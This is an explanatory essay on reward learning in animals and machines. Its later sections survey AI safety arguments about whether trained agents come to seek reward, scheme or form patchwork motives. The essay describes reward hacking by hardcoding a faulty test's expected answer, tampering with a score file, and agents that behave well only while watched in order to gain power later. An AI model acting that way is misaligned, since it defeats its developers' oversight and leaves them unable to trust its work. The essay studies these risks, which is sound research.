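# Whether learning from reward produces stable preferences, and how learned values drift from their intended goals

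## Reward, learned value and the ways a preference can be stable

In reinforcement learning, an animal or a machine changes its behaviour according to how its past actions turned out. A rat that finds food after pressing a lever presses it more often, and a game-playing program that wins after a certain move makes that move more often. The event or number that strengthens or weakens the behaviour is called the reward. Psychologists studied the process in animals for most of the twentieth century, computer scientists began turning it into algorithms in the late 1970s, and AI companies now use it to shape how language models answer questions and carry out tasks.

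Reward normally serves a purpose beyond itself, which is the intended goal. Sweetness rewards an animal because sweet things nourished its ancestors, and an engineer gives a program points because the engineer expects them to track good work. Whether learning from reward produces lasting, consistent preferences and how what an agent learns diverges from the intended goal are both open questions. The answers depend a good deal on what the learning process stores and when it revises it.

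### The prediction-error rule

The standard account of reward learning began in mathematical psychology. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, traces it to a statistical model that Bush and Mosteller published in 1951 and to Kamin's later insight that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. Rescorla and Wagner joined the two ideas in 1972. For a single stimulus their rule comes down to one line:

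V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the learned value, a stored estimate of how much reward a situation, object or action leads to. The reward received is r, and the learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the prediction error. The estimate rises when the reward is higher than expected and falls when it is lower.

If α = 0.1, the reward is 1 on every trial and the value V starts at 0, then V is 0.1 after one trial, 0.19 after two, about 0.65 after ten and about 0.995 after fifty. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap between V and the reward. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, rearrange the rule to show that V is a running average of past rewards in which the latest counts most. With α = 0.1, the newest reward has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. An average cannot exceed its largest input,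 so a value that starts at zero never rises above the largest reward the agent has received.

If the reward stops and learning continues (r = 0), V loses a tenth of its value on every trial and halves in about seven. With a higher learning rate, V both rises and falls faster. At α = 0.5, it passes 0.99 within seven rewarded trials and halves after one unrewarded trial. Long training gives almost no protection, because V is already 0.995 after fifty rewarded trials and only reaches 1.000 after five hundred, and it then declines at the same rate. If long practice does entrench a behaviour in animals, something other than this rule must be responsible.

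Daw and Tobler note that the rule does not change the value of anything the learner does not observe. If a diner has eaten well at a restaurant fifty times and the kitchen then changes hands, V stays at 0.995 until the next meal there, whether that comes a week or ten years later. If that meal and those after it are worth −1, V falls below zero only after seven of them. A learned value may therefore last because the learner has had no new experience that would change it, regardless of how firmly the learner holds it.

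Niv describes a result that the original rule doesn't explain. If a light predicts a tone and the tone predicts fruit juice, animals come to value the light as well, even though juice never directly followed it. People value money in the same way, because it predicts food, shelter and many other things. Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference learning accounts for this by counting the value of the next situation as part of what the present one delivers. The prediction error becomes r + γV(next) − V(now), where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Situations that only lead to reward therefore acquire learned values too. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the situation that delivers the reward settles at a value of 1, the one before it at 0.9 and the one before that at 0.81.

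There is good evidence that brains compute something like this error. Daw and Tobler describe a primate experiment in which five images signalled a drink with probabilities from zero to one. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fired more strongly at the drink when the image had signalled a lower probability of it. A signal that registered only reward would have been the same size whenever the drink came. When an expected drink failed to come, the neurons' firing dipped.

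### Reward as a multiplier on changes to a policy

Many artificial systems do not choose by looking up stored values. Their training adjusts the policy itself, meaning the rule that maps situations to actions. In a neural network the policy depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. The basic policy-gradient update is:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

The term π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ takes action a in situation s. Its gradient, marked by ∇, gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the probability of the action just taken. The update moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to G, the total reward that followed the action.

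An example with two buttons and a policy with one parameter, θ, shows how reward changes behavior. The probability of pressing the left button is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ = 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. Starting from θ = 0, the agent presses left and receives a reward of 1. This raises θ by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the probability of pressing left to 0.5125. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.525, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.4875.

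Reward appears in the update but not in the policy. The policy takes in the situation s and outputs probabilities. G need not be among its inputs, and the network can become very good at pressing the left button without representing reward internally. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." On this view, reward helps shape what the agent becomes, but the agent may or may not also pursue it. The mathematics leaves both possibilities open, because a network may well form a representation of reward if its situations contain clues about where reward comes from. Turner added in 2025 that he had overlooked one way this could happen. A language model has read a great deal of text before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may produce thoughts about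 reward early on, and training may then strengthen them.

The two kinds of update also behave differently when reward stops. A stored value decays, as described above. In the plain policy-gradient update, the change is multiplied by the reward, so a reward of zero leaves the policy as it was. Most practical versions subtract a running average of past rewards from G, which adds noise, but in a simple choice like the two buttons the average change is still zero. A policy's persistence after reward stops is therefore weak evidence of a firm preference, and further training towards a different reward is a stronger test.

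### Stored value against planning

An agent can also choose by predicting what its actions will lead to. This requires a model of its surroundings (such as "the lever releases a pellet") and a current estimate of what each outcome is worth. Researchers call this model-based control, and they call choosing by stored value model-free control.

After fifty rewarded lever presses, a model-free agent assigns pressing a value of 0.995. If the agent then learns, away from the lever, that the pellets have become poisonous, that value does not change and the agent still presses. A planning agent predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, finds that the pellet is now worth −1, and does not press, even the first time. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, a 2015 paper on how people and animals mix the two methods, describes the tradeoff. Planning several steps ahead is slow and takes a lot of computation,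 but it takes account of changes in the world immediately. Using stored values is fast and takes little computation, but the values don't record which outcome made an action worthwhile.

An animal does not always need to replace its stored values when its bodily state changes. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) points out that if the change rescales every reward in the same way, turning each r into ar + b with a positive, the best course of action stays the same. For example, a general increase in appetite that doubles the value of all foods leaves their ranking unchanged. The old ranking can become wrong when the value of one outcome changes and the rest do not.

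Living brains do not cleanly separate model-free and model-based learning. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, had people make two-stage decisions and then rate an irrelevant feature that had been in view at the time. Reward changed the ratings, as a model-free account predicts, but the change depended on whether the person should have taken the action, which they could work out only from a model of the task. *Reward Bases* (2024) reports that the dopamine response to a lever is already lower on the first trial after its reward has lost value, before the animal has met that reward again at the lever. Standard temporal-difference learning cannot produce that result. In an example from slides by the philosopher de Font Reaulx, someone wants a doughnut, reads "600 calories", and wants it less, with no new reward in between.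 The prediction that a value changes only after new experience is therefore about pure model-free learning, and it holds for a whole animal only to the extent that model-free learning controls what the animal does.

### Three tests of a stable preference

A preference can be stable in at least three senses, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for all three. A preference is persistent if it survives after the reward stops or further training begins. Preferences are coherent if they fit a single ranking of the options, so that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. A preference is general if it holds across contexts and ways of asking.

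It is easy to train a policy whose preferences are persistent but not coherent. For example, a policy can be shown two of the objects from rock, paper, scissors at a time and rewarded for picking the winner. It will learn to choose paper over rock, scissors over paper and rock over scissors. If its parameters are then frozen, it will keep making these choices forever. The preferences are also general, because they hold in any room and under any phrasing the policy was trained on. But they are incoherent, because no ranking of the three objects fits them. This happens even though the training succeeded and the policy earns every available reward.

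An agent that keeps one table of stored values and always picks the option with the highest value makes coherent choices at any given moment, because numbers fall into a single order. Its choices are also general, because it uses the same table everywhere. But if the rewards are reversed, its order of preference also reverses within about seven trials of each option.

Theoretical work also addresses coherence in the stricter sense. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) examines the assumption that maximising a reward can express any goal. It draws on an analysis by Bowling and colleagues, which found that a reward function of the usual kind can capture a preference only if the preference meets five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic conditions for expected utility, and the fifth concerns timing. Completeness, one of the classic four,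 requires that any two options be comparable, even a walk on the beach and breakfast. A designer who writes down a reward has in effect made all these comparisons, whether or not the intended goal included them. The axioms limit which preferences a reward can express, but an agent trained on that reward may still end up with preferences that violate them.

Of the ways a preference can be stable, generality has failed most clearly in experiments. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had sixty people learn by trial and error to choose between abstract symbols, which always appeared in the same pairs. In one pair, the symbols paid €1 with a chance of 75% or 25%. In another, they paid €0.10 with the same chances, and two further pairs had losses in place of gains. People learned to pick the better symbol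 within each pair. They were then tested, without feedback, on choices that could pair any two symbols. They chose the symbol with a 75% chance of €0.10, worth 7.5 cents on average, 71% of the time it appeared, but the one with a 25% chance of €1, worth 25 cents, only 41% of the time. They also chose the less valuable symbol more often when these two were paired directly.

The rule that best fitted these choices combined each reward's face value with its value relative to the pair it came from. In the relative part, €0.10 counted as a full success if it was the most one could win in that pair. With the two parts weighted equally, the better ten-cent symbol ends with a learned value of about 0.41 and the worse one-euro symbol with 0.25. The ten-cent symbol has the higher value whenever the relative part makes up more than roughly a quarter of the total weight. The learned values lead to sensible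 choices within each pair, and errors appear only when the person uses them to compare symbols from different pairs.

Later work finds the same pattern but disputes the mechanism. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which 75 participants chose between the best option from a losing context and the worst option from a winning one. They picked the better of the two only 40% of the time. A model that rescales rewards explained the result adequately, but so did one in which people add a reward of their own for doing well. Honeybees show the effect too. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) cites bees that had come to expect a 50% sugar solution and were then more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees without that expectation.

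### Sensitivity to outcomes

Observers easily confuse whether an action persists with whether it responds to the current value of its outcome. For example, two rats might learn to press a lever for pellets that later make them ill. One stops pressing because it still prefers food that doesn't sicken it, so its preference has persisted even though its action has not. The other keeps pressing, but it may no longer have any preference for the pellets, so the rat with the steadier behaviour may be the one with less of a preference.

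Psychologists distinguish habits from actions guided by their outcomes using outcome devaluation, a test that makes an outcome unwanted and checks whether the animal keeps performing the action that used to earn it. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes the early form of the test, in which the experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, pairs the food with a drug that causes nausea, and then returns the animal to the lever without food. The experimenter withholds food at this stage because an animal that received it could relearn the value of pressing from the bad experience, and the test would no longer show what had guided the action before. If the animal keeps pressing, the action is a habit, triggered by its context. Animals show both patterns, depending largely on how they were trained. Smith and Graybiel also warn that an action's disappearance doesn't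 prove the habit is gone, since a habit that fades when reward stops can return quickly when reward resumes. The simple rule overwrites V as it learns, so it cannot represent a dormant habit.

### Where drift can enter

An agent's later conduct can diverge from its designer's purpose at four points. "Drift" is a loose word for this, since some of the gaps exist from the start of training and only show later.

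The reward may misstate the intended goal. Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand algebra and rewards a tutoring program by their test scores. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Suppose also that honest teaching produces understanding of 0.8 and a score of 0.7, while drilling pupils on leaked questions produces 0.2 and 0.9. The reward then ranks drilling above teaching, so a program whose learned values are perfectly accurate will drill. Researchers call the wrong ranking reward misspecification, and they call high-scoring behaviour that fails the goal reward hacking. In a later essay, TurnTrout gives the example of language models writing the expected answers to a software test straight into the code, and he distinguishes this from wanting reward for its own sake. Writing the reward more carefully will not always help. Abel and colleagues cite proofs that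 the usual single-number reward cannot express some goals, including risk-sensitive ones.

When the reward is a person's judgement, people can't judge every output, so engineers train a reward model on a sample of judgements to predict the rest. The model's errors add to any errors in the judgements, and optimisation favours outputs that the model overrates. If a reward model scores a thousand equally good answers with random errors of standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring answer will be the most overrated, by about 3.2 on average. Fresh human judgements of the chosen answers would expose this error, but they would not expose a fault in the human judgements themselves.

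Even a correct reward does not determine what the agent learns to pursue. In Turner's example, an agent is rewarded if and only if it reaches a goal, which happens to be the only red object in the training environment. Every update that favours reaching the goal then equally favours reaching red things. The two policies would behave differently if a red object were placed somewhere else, but nothing in the training record shows which one the agent has learned. The argument leaves open which feature a given learner will come to pursue.

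Daw and Tobler explain an effect in animal conditioning called blocking: if a dog has already learned that a bell predicts meat, and a light then appears together with the bell, the dog learns little about the light. The Rescorla–Wagner rule adds the values of all the stimuli present to make one prediction. If the meat is worth 1, the bell contributes 1 and the light contributes 0, the prediction error is zero and the light's value does not change. A designer who wanted an agent to learn about the light could therefore see perfect predictions in training even though the agent had learned about the bell instead.

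The remaining gap opens after learning has succeeded. A learned value can persist after its outcome changes, as the diner's did when the kitchen changed hands, even if the reward and the agent's grasp of it were never wrong. It is harder to explain why a cue would pull more strongly than its outcome was ever worth, because under the plain rule V is an average of past rewards and cannot settle above them. One possible cause is interference with the error signal. If a substance added 0.5 to every prediction error, V would settle at 1.5 for a reward of 1. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* addresses another possible cause, in which a change in the body's state alters a cue's pull at once, before the animal can relearn what the cue leads to.

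## Arguments about what a reward-trained agent comes to want

A training record can fit several motives, as in Turner's example of the red goal. AI safety researchers have therefore tried to work out which motives an agent is likely to have by reasoning about how training changes it. Some expect capable agents to pursue reward itself, while others expect them to have several narrower motives, each of which helped to earn reward at some point.

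A coding agent whose developers want working software illustrates the disagreement. They assign it programming tasks, test its code, and give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. One task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 2.5, but the person who wrote the test entered 3 by mistake. The agent can write a correct function and receive 0, or make the function return 3 for that list and receive 1.

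### Why an agent might come to pursue reward

The AI safety researcher Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains one model on a wide range of hard tasks, with people scoring much of its work. As the model becomes more capable, it learns that it is a machine learning model, how its training works, and what its evaluators look for. Cotra calls this situational awareness. The company would be unlikely to try to prevent it, because an assistant that understands its situation is more useful and machine learning research is one of the jobs the company wants the model to do.

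The evaluators make mistakes, some of them systematic. When the model knows they are wrong, it gets more reward for telling them what they believe than for telling them the truth. Cotra gives the example of a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s that works out that the Earth goes round the Sun. A policy of exploiting such mistakes, which she calls "playing the training game", scores higher than a policy of honesty. Better evaluators and harder tests change which mistakes the model can exploit. Even if the developers removed every mistake, honesty would only score as well as playing the training game.

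Cotra's conclusion is more about strategy than motive. A model might play the training game because it wants reward, or because high scores serve some other purpose, and she thinks either kind of model would eventually have reason to take control from its developers. In *AI Goals Forecast*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2025) sets out an argument about motives. An agent that aims at anything other than being reinforced will sometimes meet a training situation in which pursuing its aim reduces its reward. Each time, training shifts it a little towards caring about reinforcement. Training on varied tasks adds to this pressure, because the aim of scoring well applies to coding a median function, playing chess and writing an essay, while the aim of writing correct code applies only to the first.

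The two-button update from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how fast the agent's approach changes. Let p be the probability that the coding agent tries to work out what will pass rather than what is correct, and assume it carries out either approach perfectly. If five tasks in a hundred have a faulty test, the first approach earns 1.00 on average and the second 0.95. The expected change in the log-odds of p is then α · p(1 − p) · 0.05 per task. With α = 0.1 and a starting point of 1%, p takes about 21,600 tasks to reach 50% and about 2,700 more to reach 90%. If only one task in a thousand has a faulty test, reaching 50% takes about 1.1 million tasks. If no tests are faulty, the expected change is zero.

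The argument is sound about the direction of the pressure but much less informative about the outcome. Kokotajlo himself notes that training has a finite number of steps, and that conflicts between reward and the agent's other aims may be too rare to matter. There may also be no such conflicts in training, or some other feature of the tasks may track reward perfectly and be easier to learn as a goal. He adds that most people are not obsessed with their own reinforcement. The nearest cases he finds are people addicted to heroin and egoists who consciously put their own happiness first.

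The aim is also ambiguous, because an agent might want to be reinforced or might want to do whatever the training process would have reinforced. Kokotajlo points out that these aims diverge when training ends, and also if the agent becomes able to edit the code that grades it. An agent that wants to be reinforced would then have a reason to edit the code, while the other kind would keep producing the sort of work that used to score well.

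### Turner's argument for many motives

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the starting point. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. An agent that merely gets a lot of reward does not qualify. In his example, a reward optimizer would choose the reward signal that normally follows eating pizza over the pizza itself.

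Turner's main argument is that a reward can strengthen only the computations that led to the rewarded action. When the coding agent writes a working median function, those computations involve sorting the list, checking whether its length is even and averaging the middle two numbers. The reward makes them more likely in similar situations. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if such thoughts were already helping to choose the agent's actions. In 2022 Turner saw no more reason to expect this than to expect an agent that works in a blue room to care about blue walls. His later concession about language models, which have read about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, makes this comparison much weaker for the systems that companies now train.

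He also argues that reasoning from selection would lead to a false conclusion about people. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not treat that as their overriding aim. Some reinforcement learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to converge on the policy with the most reward, but he does not think these guarantees apply to real agents, because they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug on the far side of the world. Real agents explore only a small part of what they could do, partly because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

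Turner also argues that a capable agent could keep its learned preferences by avoiding experiences that would change them. Suppose a robot has learned to care about putting rubbish away and then discovers the button that delivers its reward. It can predict that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and that the rubbish would then stay on the floor. Because it currently cares about putting rubbish away, it doesn't press the button. Turner offers the same explanation for why people who know what heroin does mostly avoid it.

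In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because human motives such as the fear of death seem to come from more than a search for reward. He also doubted that limited exploration could keep the task as the agent's goal, unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

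Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, answered that the order of events matters. In an agent's first few examples, reward and task completion may always go together, and the agent may come to want to complete the task. If it is already clever and self-aware by the time the two diverge, it can avoid situations that would train it to want reward instead. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the two diverge only in extreme cases, such as when the agent seizes the reward mechanism. He found it much less plausible if small mismatches are everywhere, because the agent can then almost always get slightly more reward by thinking about how its evaluator will react.

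Coding agents seem closer to Finnveden's second case. A faulty test is part of the task, so the agent doesn't have to search for it as it would for a hidden button. An agent that tries to pass the test gets the reward without having planned to. Turner's self-protection argument assumes that the agent foresees the danger, but an agent has little warning of small grading errors.

Turner also narrowed the claim in a note he added to the essay in September 2023, which restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods. A later discussion, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, quotes him as saying that he should have stated this at the outset. Seth Herd argues there that people plan with a model of the world, at least for important decisions, and that capable agents built along similar lines will optimise for reward unless their designers take great care to prevent it. Turner accepted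 from the beginning that AIXI, a theoretical agent that works out which plan will bring the most reward, would pursue reward. The disagreement is over how closely real systems will resemble AIXI.

### Shard theory

Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope developed the positive half of the argument into shard theory, an account of how an agent's values form. A shard is a piece of computation that becomes active in certain contexts and that steered the agent towards reward in the past. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, gives the example of a baby tasting a lollipop. The sugar sets off a reward circuit, which cannot distinguish the computations that led to the sugar from the baby's other recent computations. The circuit might strengthen everything that was active in the last thirty seconds. That would include reaching for a red disc, and also crying, if crying brought an adult with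 the lollipop. Some of what it strengthens is noise that later experience fails to support. The rest survives as proxies, each tied to the situations in which it led to reward.

As the agent becomes more capable, its shards begin to affect one another. *Shard Theory* describes someone who turns down the most prestigious law school because they dislike their own egotism and expect the school to feed it. It also describes a drinker who avoids bars but drinks heavily once something reminds them of alcohol. It compares the process to bargaining, and suggests that perfect bargaining would make an agent behave roughly as if it had a single set of priorities. On this account, coherence develops late and is a matter of degree, while generality is weak from the start because which shard is active depends on the context.

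Shard theory has trouble explaining why people get better with age at recognizing their past mistakes. It treats the brain's reward circuits as fixed and simple, so they should be no better at assigning credit at fifty than at five, a problem the overview acknowledges. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a sympathetic critique, agrees that the details of training determine how an agent turns out, but finds it hard to derive testable, non-obvious predictions about policy-gradient agents. The theory is hard to falsify because it allows almost any collection of proxies.

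The critique also describes how an agent could still end up wireheading, or getting reward by interfering with the mechanism that produces it. The agent would have to be highly competent, explore out of built-in curiosity, think in abstract concepts, understand that reinforcement learning trains it, learn where the reward is stored, become curious about setting it to a high value, have the power to do so, and overlook the effect on its own goals. If each of these eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met about 17% of the time. They are probably not independent, though, since a highly competent agent is more likely to meet several of the others.

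*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* suggests that an agent that learns to plan well for a few outcomes closely linked to reward might lose its older habits, because they no longer help and sometimes get in the way. This would undermine much of shard theory, since the patchwork of motivations it describes would exist only during a stage of training, and the finished agent would have a few strong goals.

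### Gao's reply on tampering

Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that trained policies do not have reward as their goal. He goes further and argues that a policy running on a real computer cannot care about "reward" as such, because no single thing in the world corresponds to the word. The coding agent's tests run and produce a result. A program turns the result into a number, stores it in memory and uses it to change the agent's parameters, and the developers later decide which version to keep. Each of these events is an ordinary fact about the world that an agent could care about, and its behavior would depend on which one it cared about.

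Gao nevertheless thinks wireheading can be likely. Of all the policies the agent could have, some write correct code and others change the stored number directly. The policies that change the number score at least as well as the rest, and better whenever a task is hard, so a learning process that searched thoroughly would settle on them. Whether a real one does depends on how powerful the search is, how easy tampering is, and which policies the learning process is biased toward.

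He applies the same reasoning to people. The brain's reward circuits are crude, but the rest of the brain can foresee what electrodes or drugs would do and avoid them. Addiction occurs when that foresight fails and the circuits reshape a person's desires afterward. Even if an agent has no prior desire for reward, triggering it directly once, by accident or out of curiosity, is enough for the update to strengthen whatever led to the act.

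The natural objection is that training can strengthen only what the agent has tried. If the coding agent never opens the file that holds its score, it learns nothing from the reward it would have gained by editing it. Like Turner's argument, this objection relies on limited exploration, and it has the same weakness. A learning algorithm that planned its own experiments would try more options, and even a simple one will eventually find the file if it is in the agent's working folder.

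A designer can also remove some of the incentive to tamper with the reward. If a planning agent evaluates outcomes with a reward defined over what its own world model represents, corrupting the reward code does not improve a plan's score. The agent then has no general reason to tamper, though it can still misunderstand what the designer meant.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the behavioural selection model in December 2025. It treats the earlier positions as rival guesses about a single process. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a recurring piece of an agent's computation that influences what the agent does. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others, and developers then decide which version of the agent to release. The model is a way to work out which patterns survive both steps.

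To answer, one draws a causal graph of what a pattern's actions lead to. For the coding agent the chain might run as follows:

code that returns 3 → the test passes → the agent gets a reward of 1 → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the agent's behaviour in deployment → the pattern's goals gain power in the long run

The most important point on the chain is influence in deployment, when people use the agent for real work. A pattern is fit to the extent that its own actions cause it to have that influence. The next question is where on the chain a pattern's aim lies. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), in which Mallen extended the model, three kinds of pattern can reach the highest fitness.

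Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment or at something that comes just before it, such as reward. Schemers aim at something that comes after it, such as long-term power, and want influence as a means to that end. Kludges are mixtures of motives aimed at things that come earlier still, such as a habit of matching whatever a failing test expects combined with a habit of flattering the user. A kludge reaches the highest fitness only if its parts happen to fit the training tasks very closely.

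All three write the same code for the faulty median test. The reward-seeker returns 3 because that earns reward. The schemer returns 3 because a low score might lead training to change it before it can act on its plans. The kludge returns 3 because the test failed and expected 3. They earn the same reward on every task where one action is clearly the most rewarded, so observing an agent on such training tasks cannot change the relative probabilities of the three explanations. If reward-seeking seemed four times as likely as scheming beforehand, it is still four times as likely after the agent completes a million of these tasks flawlessly, because both explanations predict that behavior equally well.

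When several motives fit training equally well, which one an agent acquires depends on what Redwood Research calls the implicit priors of training, meaning a given learner's tendency to arrive at some motives more easily than others. A single aim that applies everywhere has an advantage over a patchwork of motives, because every task strengthens it. A schemer shares that advantage but must also reason that it should seek reward only while this serves its real goal. Training never uses that exception, so it may fade. However, Kokotajlo notes that almost any goal could motivate an agent to do well in training, which gives scheming many possible starting points. Neither consideration has been quantified.

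The tie is exact only in ideal cases. A real kludge will miss some rewards that a perfect reward-seeker would collect, and a real reward-seeker will sometimes misjudge its grader. Developers can also change which motives training selects for. In one technique, inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable, so that an agent that wants to follow instructions can collect the reward too. If this works, an agent with the intended motive no longer earns less reward on flawed tests than agents with other motives.

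### Varieties of fitness-seeking

Several points on the causal graph are close to selection, and Mallen sees no reason to single out reward among them. The classic reward-seeker wants a high score on the current episode, where an episode is the set of actions that share a reward. Another agent might care only about the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it.

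When the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted, every action has the same return and the two agents behave identically. They can behave differently if a reviewer also scores individual steps and each score counts only towards the step it judges. An agent that cares about the return on each action may then spoil the finished program to make one step look good. Redwood Research suspects that such an agent might be less dangerous, because a single action gives it little opportunity to take over anything. The essay puts little weight on this, since the agent's actions might still work together.

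An influence-seeker wants to be the version that the developers keep and use, whether or not that brings reward. Suppose the developers offer an agent the maximum reward for openly breaking a rule, and the agent believes the offer but knows that the developers will withdraw the agent from use afterwards. The reward-seeker accepts because it cares only about its current score, while the influence-seeker refuses and behaves well so that it stays in use.

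If developers discard every agent that accepts, they could end up with influence-seekers that are harder to recognise. Mallen describes another route, in which a single agent's values change. A schemer first seeks influence to carry out a long-term plan. Because training never requires the plan, it fades, and the agent is left wanting influence for its own sake. Similarly, a person who first wants money for a particular purpose can come to want it for its own sake.

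Mallen does not expect to find these types in pure form. Mixed agents would differ in an important way in how they treat the possibility that they are still in training. Some would always act as though a grader might be watching, however slim the chance. Others would relax as they became more confident that nobody was grading them, and their other motives would then have more influence on what they did. That would help if those motives included some decent ones, but not if they included a slight interest in long-term power.

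### When varied training favours reward-seeking

A toy mathematical model examines one of the implicit priors, the advantage of an aim that applies everywhere. It sorts each attempt at a task into reward-seeking or not, so that the average reward in one training environment is

R = p · S + (1 − p) · L

Here p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, S is what it earns when it does, and L is what it earns from habits that suit that environment. Under plain gradient ascent, the log-odds of p rise in proportion to p(1 − p)(S − L), so reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more than the habits do. But the habits improve with practice. If p starts close to zero in a single environment, the habits usually come to earn as much as reward-seeking before it has spread, and it stays rare.

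Adding environments can change the result. If the tendency to think about reward carries over fully across environments and the habits do not carry over at all, then with N environments the tendency receives N updates for every update to a local habit. Suppose S is fixed at 0.8, L starts at 0.2, and the tendency and the habits learn at the same rate. If the agent starts out reasoning about reward in 1% of its attempts, it takes a little under thirty environments for reward-seeking to reach even odds before the habits catch up. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 260.

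The model's simulations with more varied environments show the same tendency, under the assumptions that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the habits do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant. This gives some support to the worry that companies may encourage reward-seeking by training on an ever wider range of tasks. Researchers have reported reward-seeking reasoning in at least one language model.

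The argument relies heavily on its assumptions, however. Thinking about a grader does not sort the list or find its middle, so S should depend on L, but the basic version of the model keeps them separate. The model also treats reward-seeking as a single quantity that an attempt either contains or lacks. Finally, arithmetic and the habit of reading instructions carefully apply to many tasks, just as reward-seeking does. If careful reading leads to as much reward as thinking about the grader, varied training strengthens it just as much.

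### The missing role of reflection

In the behavioural selection model, an agent's motives are whatever training left behind. But people also change their motives by thinking about them, and they adopt ideals from their culture that were never specifically rewarded in childhood. The software developer Oliver Habryka objected that the model leaves out this kind of reflection. Mallen accepts the objection and thinks reflection might be the main influence on what AI systems want.

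Reflection could matter most for the motives that rank as fittest in the model. Redwood Research gives two reasons to doubt that fitness-seeking would survive much of it. First, wanting a high score now gives an agent no reason to shape its future motives, so if the agent also has a faint long-term goal, only that goal gives it such a reason. Second, "reward" has a clear meaning in a training run but very little in unfamiliar circumstances. An agent that controlled its own reward process would have to decide what now counted as a high score, without an answer from its training.

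If copies of an agent share notes or a common store of memories, one copy's conclusions can reach the others, and the group's motives could drift without further reward. This makes it harder to argue that preferences persist, because an agent could keep a motive through every attempt to train it away and then abandon it in response to an argument.

### What each view predicts when the tests are wrong

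The coding agent's faulty test distinguishes an agent with the intended motive from the others, because only that agent returns 2.5 and accepts a reward of zero. Distinguishing the others from one another requires observing the agent outside training, on a job with no tests and on a job where it could edit a file that records its score.

| What the agent cares about | Faulty test in training | Real job, no tests | Real job, editable score file |
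|---|---|---|---|
| Correct software | Returns 2.5 | Returns 2.5 | Leaves the file alone |
| Reward on the episode | Returns 3 | Returns what a grader would probably accept | Edits the file if it believes the score counts |
| Influence in deployment | Returns 3 if scores decide which version survives | Returns 2.5 to stay in use | Leaves the file alone if someone might notice |
| Long-term power | Returns 3 | Returns 2.5 unless an error helps its plans | Leaves the file alone until editing it is safe and useful |
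| A mixture of trained habits | Returns 3 if failing tests trigger a habit of matching them | Returns 2.5, as nothing triggers the habit | Leaves the file alone unless training strengthened editing |

Shard theory's prediction, in the bottom row, depends on the agent's history. An agent that met only correct tests in training would have learned to edit its code until the tests passed. On the median task, that habit could lead it to return 3 without thinking about reward. Gao's argument adds another possibility to the same row. If the agent once earned reward in training by changing a score file, it might look for similar files in later jobs, including files that no longer affect anything.

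Most rows give the same prediction for the job without tests. A grader would usually accept the correct median, so even the reward-seeker has reason to return 2.5. Ordinary good work in deployment is therefore weak evidence of a good motive. The agent's handling of the score file is more informative, but under three of the motives it would leave the file alone when someone might be watching. An agent that returns 3 on the faulty test has hacked its reward, but that doesn't identify its motive either. It may want reward, have a longer plan, or simply have a habit of making error messages go away.

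The arguments show that several motives can fit the same training and would lead to different behaviour outside it, but not which motive training will produce. That depends on what a particular learner picks up first and most easily. Experiments with small agents have shown how hard this is to guess in advance, even when the reward is correct. In 2025 Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated the probability that pursuit of reinforcement would feature prominently in the goals of a hypothetical AI system able to do the work of research engineers. Their answers were 50%, 5% and 20%. Their estimates that such a system would pursue different goals in different circumstances were much closer, at 80%, 90% and 80%.

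## Theorems on optimising an imperfect proxy

Researchers can study how behaviour drifts from its intended goal without settling what the agent wants. They score each policy on both the proxy and the intended goal, then ask how the second score changes as training raises the first. The usual answer is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The law is informal and has many exceptions. Since 2022, researchers have proved versions of it that hold under stated conditions, and how much these theorems matter depends on whether real training meets those conditions.

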